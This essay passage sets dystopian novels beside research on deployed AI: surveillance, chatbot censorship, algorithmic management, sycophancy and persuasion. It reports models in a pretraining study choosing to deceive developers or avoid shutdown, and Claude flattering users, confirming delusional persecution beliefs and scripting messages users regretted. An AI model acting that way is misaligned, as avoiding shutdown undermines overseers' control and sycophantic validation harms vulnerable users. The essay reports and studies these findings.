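Content analysis can show which dangers stories about AI describe, but not whether anyone believes those dangers are real. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019) sorted the ideas in 300 fictional and non-fictional works into four pairs. Each pair is a hope and a fear that could come true through the same development, depending largely on whether people stay in control.

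People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear that they will become less human in the process ("immortality" and "inhumanity"). They hope it will give them power over others, but fear that it will turn on them ("dominance" and "uprising"). The other two pairs are closer to Huxley. People hope for a life free of work, but fear that nobody will need them ("ease" and "obsolescence"). They hope AI will satisfy their desires, but fear that they will come to prefer machines to one another ("gratification" and "alienation").

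Cave and Dihal cite *R.U.R.*, "The Machine Stops" and "With Folded Hands" but none of the three novels, so the comparison with Huxley that follows is not theirs.

Ease and obsolescence match his novel badly, because Mond deliberately keeps his citizens in work.

Gratification matches *Brave New World* very well, since soma, casual sex and the feelies meet almost all the citizens' desires. Alienation matches only in part. Huxley's citizens lack a strong attachment to anyone in particular, but they are hardly ever alone, and nearly all their pleasures involve other people. Someone who prefers a machine's company to a friend's is more like the people in Forster's underground cells.

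### What the British public expected

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal used the same pairs of hopes and fears to survey 1,078 members of an online panel, weighting the answers to represent the United Kingdom. The 15 per cent who had not heard of AI, or were unsure, got no further questions about it. The others saw eight short statements, one for each hope and fear, in random order and not labelled as hopes or fears. They rated each statement from 1 to 10 for how they felt about it and again for how likely they thought it was. Scores of 1 to 3 counted as "concerned" or "unlikely", and scores of 8 to 10 as "excited" or "likely".

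| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier (ease) | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising (obsolescence) | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Become the perfect friend (gratification) | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Make people prefer AI to human company (alienation) | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
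| Let people live for ever (immortality) | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Make people more machine than human (inhumanity) | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Strengthen the country's military (dominance) | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Let computers become more powerful than people (uprising) | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

The answers on gratification are the most relevant to Huxley. The statement described a friend who would always listen and be "ready to meet our every desire". It mentioned no drawback, but nearly three times as many people were concerned as excited. Cave and colleagues suggest that respondents saw the danger behind the pleasant wording. If so, many people do not need a novel to make them distrust an offer of complete satisfaction.

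These percentages are hard to reconcile with the average score that Cave and colleagues report for the same statement, which is 6, slightly on the excited side of the scale. With 30 per cent of scores at 3 or below and only 11 per cent at 8 or above, the average could be 6 only if nearly everybody else chose 6 or 7. The concern about perfect friends may therefore have been milder than the percentages suggest.

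Cave and colleagues also admit to a mistake in their wording. They meant obsolescence to concern jobs and alienation to concern personal relationships, but their statement about obsolescence mentioned both. It is therefore unclear whether the 51 per cent who were concerned about obsolescence feared for their work or their relationships. The comparison between ease and obsolescence has the same problem.

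None of the eight statements described a government using AI to watch or control its citizens, so the survey did not measure the fear most people associate with Orwell. The statement about inhumanity comes closest to Zamyatin's *We*, in which the State Journal urges people to become as perfect as machines, but respondents were least familiar with that statement.

The survey gives a little evidence about how much fiction shapes people's idea of AI. When 622 respondents described AI as if to a friend, only 14 mentioned fiction, and they named only films and television series, including Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* six times and *The Terminator* twice. Nobody named any of the three novels. But the question asked what AI is, and people who defined it sensibly may still have got their fears from stories.

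About 62 per cent of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some cited their age or lack of expertise, and others said companies and politicians never listen. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" These respondents felt powerless over AI before any superintelligence existed.

### Wording and metaphor in more recent research

Public familiarity with AI has grown greatly since 2019, so older survey answers may not reflect present fears. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the common complaint that journalists and companies mislead the public when they use words such as "thinks" and "decides", which make software sound human. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans online and gave most of them seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems.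 One version of the articles used human-sounding language, and the other replaced it. For example, a phrase about how models "think and make the decisions they do" became one about their mechanisms.

Before and after reading, participants judged who was responsible when AI caused harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it would replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing worked, and whether AI was good for society. After excluding people who failed a reading test, Hou and colleagues had 815 responses. They found that human-sounding language had little or no effect on opinions.

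Another 97 of those participants read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Their opinions shifted substantially, and they themselves used more human-sounding language about AI. Explicit warnings changed opinions in a single sitting, while a change of vocabulary did not. As in the dystopian fiction experiments, nobody measured whether the change lasted. Hou and colleagues accept that human-sounding language might still matter after years of exposure.

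This does not necessarily contradict Jones and Paris, whose participants responded to fiction but hardly to news, because the two kinds of non-fiction were very different. The Thai reports described a protest without recommending one, while the articles about AI argued that it was dangerous. A fair test would give one group such an article and another a novel with the same warning, then ask both about AI. To test Huxley's theme, researchers would also need to ask whether it would be bad to depend on an AI that made people happy, a question Hou and colleagues did not ask.

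*From tools to thieves* (2025) analyses the metaphors that Americans use to describe AI. Among the common ones, "god", "brain" and "thief" were the best predictors of whether people trusted AI and used it. People who compared it to a god or a brain trusted it more, while those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. A god is far more powerful than a thief, so believing that AI has great power is evidently different from fearing it. The Benefactor and Big Brother also rely on subjects who revere their power.

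A metaphor can predict an attitude without having caused it. An illustrator who has lost work to an image generator might call AI a thief because she already distrusts it. Similarly, someone who calls a new surveillance system "Orwellian" may be expressing a fear that came from somewhere other than Orwell.

### Language models trained on texts about AI

Writing about AI could also affect AI systems, because developers train language models on huge collections of text that include it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models from scratch, varying only the texts about AI. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Adding synthetic texts about misbehaving AI,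 equal to about 1 per cent of the data, raised this to 51 per cent. Removing most texts about AI lowered it to 31 per cent, and adding texts about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9 per cent. The harmful effect disappeared in scenarios that the added texts did not cover. After further training of the kind developers use to make models helpful and safe, the model with the extra bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one. The benefit of the good examples held up in both tests. Tice and colleagues report that other ways of adding texts about misbehaving AI did have a lasting harmful effect. The added texts included research papers and news articles as well as science fiction, so the experiment does not isolate the influence of stories. It also gives no reason to think that training on *We*, *Nineteen Eighty-Four* or *Brave New World* would make a model behave worse, because none of them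 contains an AI character whose behaviour it could copy.

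## What deployed AI systems show about each comparison

Police forces and employers already use AI to watch people, much as the Party uses telescreens in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Studies of these systems can show how well the novels' methods of control work with present technology, but not what a superintelligence would do, because none of the systems is one.

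### Facial recognition and protest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, asked whether facial recognition helps the Chinese authorities prevent unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. When unrest rose in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, its security agencies bought more facial recognition in the next quarter. A year after buying it, they were hiring fewer police officers, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs. This is a small step toward what Davidson and colleagues worry about, rulers who no longer need soldiers and officials.

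It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the fact that when people are protesting somewhere in China, local weather such as thunder and rain affects whether others join in elsewhere. The researchers calculated how much unrest the weather would normally lead to in each place, then checked whether it led to less where the police had already bought a lot of facial recognition.

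A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much such figures usually vary) in past purchases cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. Where agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which makes sense if the agencies, like Orwell's Thought Police, had too few people to watch the footage.

The weather is effectively random, but purchases of facial recognition are not, so places that bought a lot of it may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues ruled out one such difference by showing that AI bought by public bodies such as schools and hospitals had no similar effect. The estimate of a quarter is also imprecise, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about a half. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. The title of their earlier column, *Autocratic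 AI dystopias* (2021), includes the phrase "from science fiction to social science fact", but the effect they found is modest by Oceania's standards, since most of the unrest that the weather encouraged still took place.

They also found that companies that won a first security contract in a restless area produced about 49 per cent more software within two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. This finding may matter more to forecasts of permanent tyranny, because repression and innovation helped each other, at least in this industry, which would ease Caplan's totalitarian dilemma. Facial recognition is a favourable case, though, because the police happen to want what the companies are good at making.

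*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that false predictions will weaken this kind of repression. False alarms overwhelm the security services, and people who are wrongly flagged learn that obedience does not keep them safe. Opponents the system misses can organise while the ruler feels secure. These are good reasons to expect a real system to be less effective than Orwell's, whose Thought Police hardly ever miss. But Beraja and colleagues estimate that facial recognition reduced unrest overall, despite any mistakes the police made. The harm from missed opponents might take longer than six years to appear.

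### Chatbots that do not answer

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine language models, four of them Chinese. They asked most models each question 100 times. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the five American models refused more than 3 per cent.

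One of the questions was about *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. According to the list published with the study, Pan and Xu included it because the authorities had once blocked the novel's page on Chinese-language Wikipedia, but put it among 30 less sensitive topics, for which a Chinese search engine still returned information. BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Chinese readers can probably find information about the novel more easily than about Liu Xiaobo.

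Liu won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison for calling for an end to one-party rule, but a Chinese model in the study described him as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. In Orwell's novel, Winston replaces a disgraced official in the archives with Comrade Ogilvy, a war hero he has just made up. The model's false biography resembles Ogilvy's, but it may not have been deliberate. Language models also make up facts when they have seen too little about a subject, as Pan and Xu point out, so censoring the training data could produce a false biography that no official ordered.

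Pan and Xu looked for innocent explanations of the gap between Chinese and American models. If Chinese training data were responsible, all the models should censor much more in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more in Chinese, but the language made much less difference than the model's country of origin. If the Chinese models were less capable, they should also have done badly on the less sensitive questions, but the gap there was much smaller. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before August 2023, when rules took effect that require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", but its academic origins might explain its low refusal rate equally well.

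This is strong evidence that the models differ and weaker evidence of why. Pan and Xu observed models at single moments in 2023 and 2025 and did not watch the same model before and after the rules changed. The newest model they tested is also old by now, while the system of approval has kept growing. CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, reports that 611 generative AI services had registered with the Chinese regulator by November 2025. (It also summarises Pan and Xu's refusal rates for Chinese models as 30 to 60 per cent, which leaves out ChatGLM.)

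A reader who reaches a blocked web page knows that something is missing, but a chatbot user may not notice, because the chatbot usually replies with an apology, a change of emphasis or a fluent but wrong answer. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, perhaps because an inscription on the rocks nearby praises Mao. Newspeak would remove the words needed to ask a forbidden question, whereas chatbot users still have those words and can ask whatever they like.

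### Orwell's writing machines

Julia, Winston's lover, looks after the motor of a novel-writing machine in the Party's Fiction Department. She once worked in the section that makes pornography for the proles by shuffling just six plots. Orwell had described the idea in "The Prevention of Literature", an essay published in January 1946. He thought people could probably find a way to write books by machinery, and he saw the beginnings of it in Disney films, radio features and the correspondence schools that sold aspiring authors packs of cards marked with characters and situations. He thought totalitarian literature would be produced in the same way, with bureaucrats planning each book and so many people working on it that it would be no more one person's work than a Ford car.

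Language models have proved Orwell right that human ingenuity could produce machines that write. Unlike the novel-writing machine Julia services in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which gives every reader the same book, a chatbot writes for one person at a time and answers questions. It can therefore do the work of both the department that entertains the proles and Winston's department, which tells people what happened.

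Orwell's essay is mostly about writers. He feared that a mind afraid of its own thoughts would stop producing anything worth reading, because the imagination "will not breed in captivity". Pan and Xu's results suggest a danger to readers even when writers are not afraid. An honest book about Liu Xiaobo can make little difference if most people ask a chatbot about him instead. Orwell's word "prevention" would still apply, since the book is kept from its readers even though nobody has burned it.

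### Timed work

Zamyatin based the Table of Hours on the factory management system of Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer. Taylor broke each job into small movements, timed them with a stopwatch, dropped the useless ones and gave workers written instructions for the rest, with a bonus for following them. By his own account, he nearly quadrupled the amount of pig iron that a labourer at Bethlehem Steel loaded in a day, mainly by telling the man when to lift and when to rest. Zamyatin knew industrial work first-hand because he had supervised the building of icebreakers in English shipyards during the First World War.

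The debt to Taylor is explicit in *We*. D-503 calls him the greatest genius of the ancients and wonders how they could fill whole libraries with Kant and hardly notice Taylor. His only criticism is that Taylor never thought of applying his method to all twenty-four hours of the day, and the novel extends it to the remaining hours. Taylor, who could calculate to the penny what a movement was worth, is also on the opposite side of the argument about dignity from Kant, who held that a person is beyond price.

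Software now does much of what Taylor did with a stopwatch. For the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu asked employers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about 15 uses of software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. Several would have been familiar to Taylor, such as giving instructions for a task and measuring the speed of work. Others, such as tracking workers' location and analysing the tone of their conversations, are closer to the work of Zamyatin's Guardians.

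New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work* gives the survey's adoption rates as 90 per cent of American companies and 79 per cent of European ones. These figures cover a wide range of tools, including programs that only draw up a weekly rota, so they do not show how many companies time their workers' movements. The OECD found that tools for evaluating workers, which set targets, rank people or penalise poor results, were very common only in the United States.

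The respondents were over 6,000 mid-level managers, according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, calls the adoption rates alarming. A survey of managers can show how common the tools are, but not how they affect the people being managed. The managers often thought the software improved their decisions and their own job satisfaction, but they also worried that nobody was clearly accountable for it, that its logic was hard to follow and that it did not adequately protect workers' health. D-503, who is himself managed by the timetable, has none of these worries.

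The OECD survey shows that tools related to those in O'Sullivan's Amazon warehouses are common elsewhere, but no employer in the survey has extended timing from the shift to the rest of the day, which is what Zamyatin attacked. Employees can still go home or look for another job, although changing jobs protects them less if every employer in the trade uses the same software.

### Chatbots that please

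Mond's citizens like what controls them. To compare them with chatbot users, researchers have to find out both whether the users are pleased and whether something has gone wrong for them anyway.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied people who asked either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot about a conflict with someone else. The people who were flattered became less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated the answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. The flattering model mentioned the other person less often, which may explain some of the effect. Because the experiments compared the two models directly, they are good evidence that flattery caused the difference, but they measured what people said they would do, not whether they repaired the conflict.

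Loneliness is harder to study because it changes on its own. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to a chatbot every day for a week and felt less lonely after each session. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, which didn't talk to a chatbot. The chatbot users were still less lonely than the control group on most days, so the benefit was probably real, but a study without a control group would have exaggerated it.

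A week is also too short to show whether a comfort has become a need. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for four weeks and over 300,000 messages, about 11 per person per day. They measured emotional dependence and problematic use separately from loneliness. Any test of Huxley's idea needs this separation, because soma would relieve loneliness while making people highly dependent. But participants in such a trial differ in how much they confide and why they turn to a chatbot, so a link between heavy use and loneliness could mean that chatbots isolate people or that isolated people like chatbots. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also had a commercial interest in the answer.

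### A million and a half conversations with Claude

Mitelut and colleagues could only simulate a loss of agency. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in 1.5 million real conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Disempowerment in this sense is mostly a loss of autonomy rather than agency.

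A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated the potential for harm, from none to severe. They also counted cases where the user showed signs of actual harm, such as acting on a false belief or regretting a message. The last column of the table applies their rates to a hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day.

| What the conversation contained | Share of conversations | Per 100 million |
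|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user's beliefs were distorted | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user's actions were distorted | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) | 18,000 |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable | about 0.3% (1 in 300) | about 300,000 |

The averages combine subjects with very different rates. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations.

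In some of the worst cases, Claude wrote dozens of romantic messages for a user to send word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait. Some users who sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Other users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. When users believed that relatives or spies were persecuting them, Claude sometimes told them this was "CONFIRMED". These users already held the beliefs that Claude accepted, whereas O'Brien had to force the Party's version of reality on Winston.

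Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average. Their share of the rated data also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, though Sharma and colleagues do not know whether the models changed, the users changed, or different people began giving feedback. The ratings suggest that real users would reward some of the behaviour that Williams and Carroll found with simulated users.

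The study's method has weaknesses. Claude rated Claude's own conversations. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so rating a moderate case as severe would still count as agreement. An initial filter also discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer, though the published results were not favourable to Claude. Outsiders can read the instructions that the researchers gave the rating model but not the private conversations, so they cannot check the count.

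Sharma and colleagues do not rely on a comparison with Huxley. For anyone making one, the most important limit of their study is what it counts as a sign of harm. They looked for people who regretted or resented following Claude's advice, or who acted on false beliefs, and Lenina in *Brave New World* does none of these things. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case in which a user's value judgments had been distorted, but a person whose values had changed completely would have no reason to complain. They accept that a lack of such signs does not prove that nothing happened. A study of single conversations from one week can find people who noticed being pushed against their values, but it can hardly find people who, like Huxley's characters, have settled comfortably into new ones.

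Sharma and colleagues also do not treat every loss of skill as a loss of power. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite navigation system is no worse off in their terms. This is a sensible answer to part of Krook's worry about wasted skills, but it doesn't cover the judgment a person needs to tell whether the advice is still good.

### Persuasion by fact

Huxley's state persuades by tone and repetition rather than facts. When John starts a riot against soma, the police spray the crowd with the drug and play a recording called the Synthetic Anti-Riot Speech, in which a tender voice asks everyone why they are not being happy and good together. The rioters are soon crying and kissing one another.

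AI persuades in almost the opposite way. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a person trying to change their minds. The human persuaders included random members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

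| Human persuaders | Change of opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not help them significantly. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI seems to win by producing more information than a person can type.

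This fits neither novel well, because the states in both keep information from their subjects. Someone who changes their mind after reading several hundred relevant words looks much more like a free citizen. But whoever runs the system decides which side gets the facts, and a factual claim may be false or chosen to mislead. Few people can check a reply that long before the next one arrives.

The evidence is otherwise good. The researchers randomly assigned people to talk with the AI or a human and registered their plans in advance. Several of them work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that doesn't sell chatbots. In another of the experiments, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did, so its influence goes beyond survey ratings. But participants had agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes,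 which is more attention than most campaigns get. All the conversations were also in writing, so human canvassers couldn't use their voices or faces to persuade.

Research is divided on whether AI persuades people better when it knows a lot about them, as Amodei's personal agents would. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to a reader's psychology were significantly more persuasive, and a much larger set of experiments in which personalisation added little. A government might therefore be able to persuade its citizens well enough without knowing much about them.

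### Is China Orwell and the West Huxley?

Neil Postman, an American media critic, opened *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) with a contrast that people now often apply to AI. He wrote that Orwell feared those who would ban books, while Huxley feared there would be no reason to ban a book because nobody would want to read one. Postman thought Huxley had been right about the United States, where television was turning politics into entertainment, but he accepted that Orwell had accurately described the many countries run like prisons. The popular claim that China resembles Orwell's dystopia and the West resembles Huxley's turns this contrast into a geographical division.

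Some of the evidence fits the map. Chinese police use facial recognition to reduce unrest, and Chinese chatbots refuse questions that American ones answer. The studies of flattery and dependence concern products that people choose and enjoy, such as Claude. But researchers have mostly looked for each problem where they expected to find it. Beraja and colleagues did not study American police, nor did Sharma and colleagues study users of Chinese chatbots, and the evidence might fit the map less neatly if they had.

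The OECD survey already undercuts the idea that the West is Huxleyan rather than Orwellian. It found that tools that evaluate workers were most common in the United States, the country Postman thought was amusing itself to death. In *When Science Fiction Becomes Real*, the sociologist Rob Eschmann (2026) names Orwell's novel when he writes about book bans in the United States and masked men who arrest people and send them to foreign prisons without due process. He also mentions the growth of AI surveillance, but he says his most Orwellian examples involve little technology. Those examples are a reason to doubt that the West is safely Huxleyan, but they are not much evidence about AI.

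Censorship in one country can also affect language models built in another. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) reports evidence of Chinese censorship bias in every model tested, though the classifier it relied on was wrong 9 per cent of the time. *Fortune* (2026) describes research in *Nature* on how Chinese state-controlled media enter the data that developers use to train language models, and says there is no sign that Beijing deliberately manipulated the models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. An American chatbot that readily answers a question about Tibet may still have learned part of its answer from a censored press. Surveillance equipment also crosses borders, and the deals that Beraja and colleagues used to track exports include a Chinese system for Laos, a German one for a bridge between Hong Kong and mainland China, and an Israeli one for the Brazilian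 police.

China also does not rely on fear alone. Beraja and colleagues summarise a theory of how autocracies develop, in which rulers first use force, then propaganda and censorship, and finally AI that predicts what people will do and steers them with individual rewards and penalties. In the last stage, rulers need Orwell's surveillance to deliver something like Huxley's rewards. An article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that AI could help a regime by isolating people from one another as well as by watching them. If so, a companion chatbot that kept its users happily at home might help the police even if nobody designed it to.

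Postman's contrast does not account for *We*, where the state promises happiness and executes people who get in its way. It also simplifies *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which the Party watches its own members but merely entertains most of the proles. Orwell divided surveillance and entertainment by class, not by country. An American warehouse worker may now experience both kinds of control in one day, when software times his work and a chatbot agrees with him at home.
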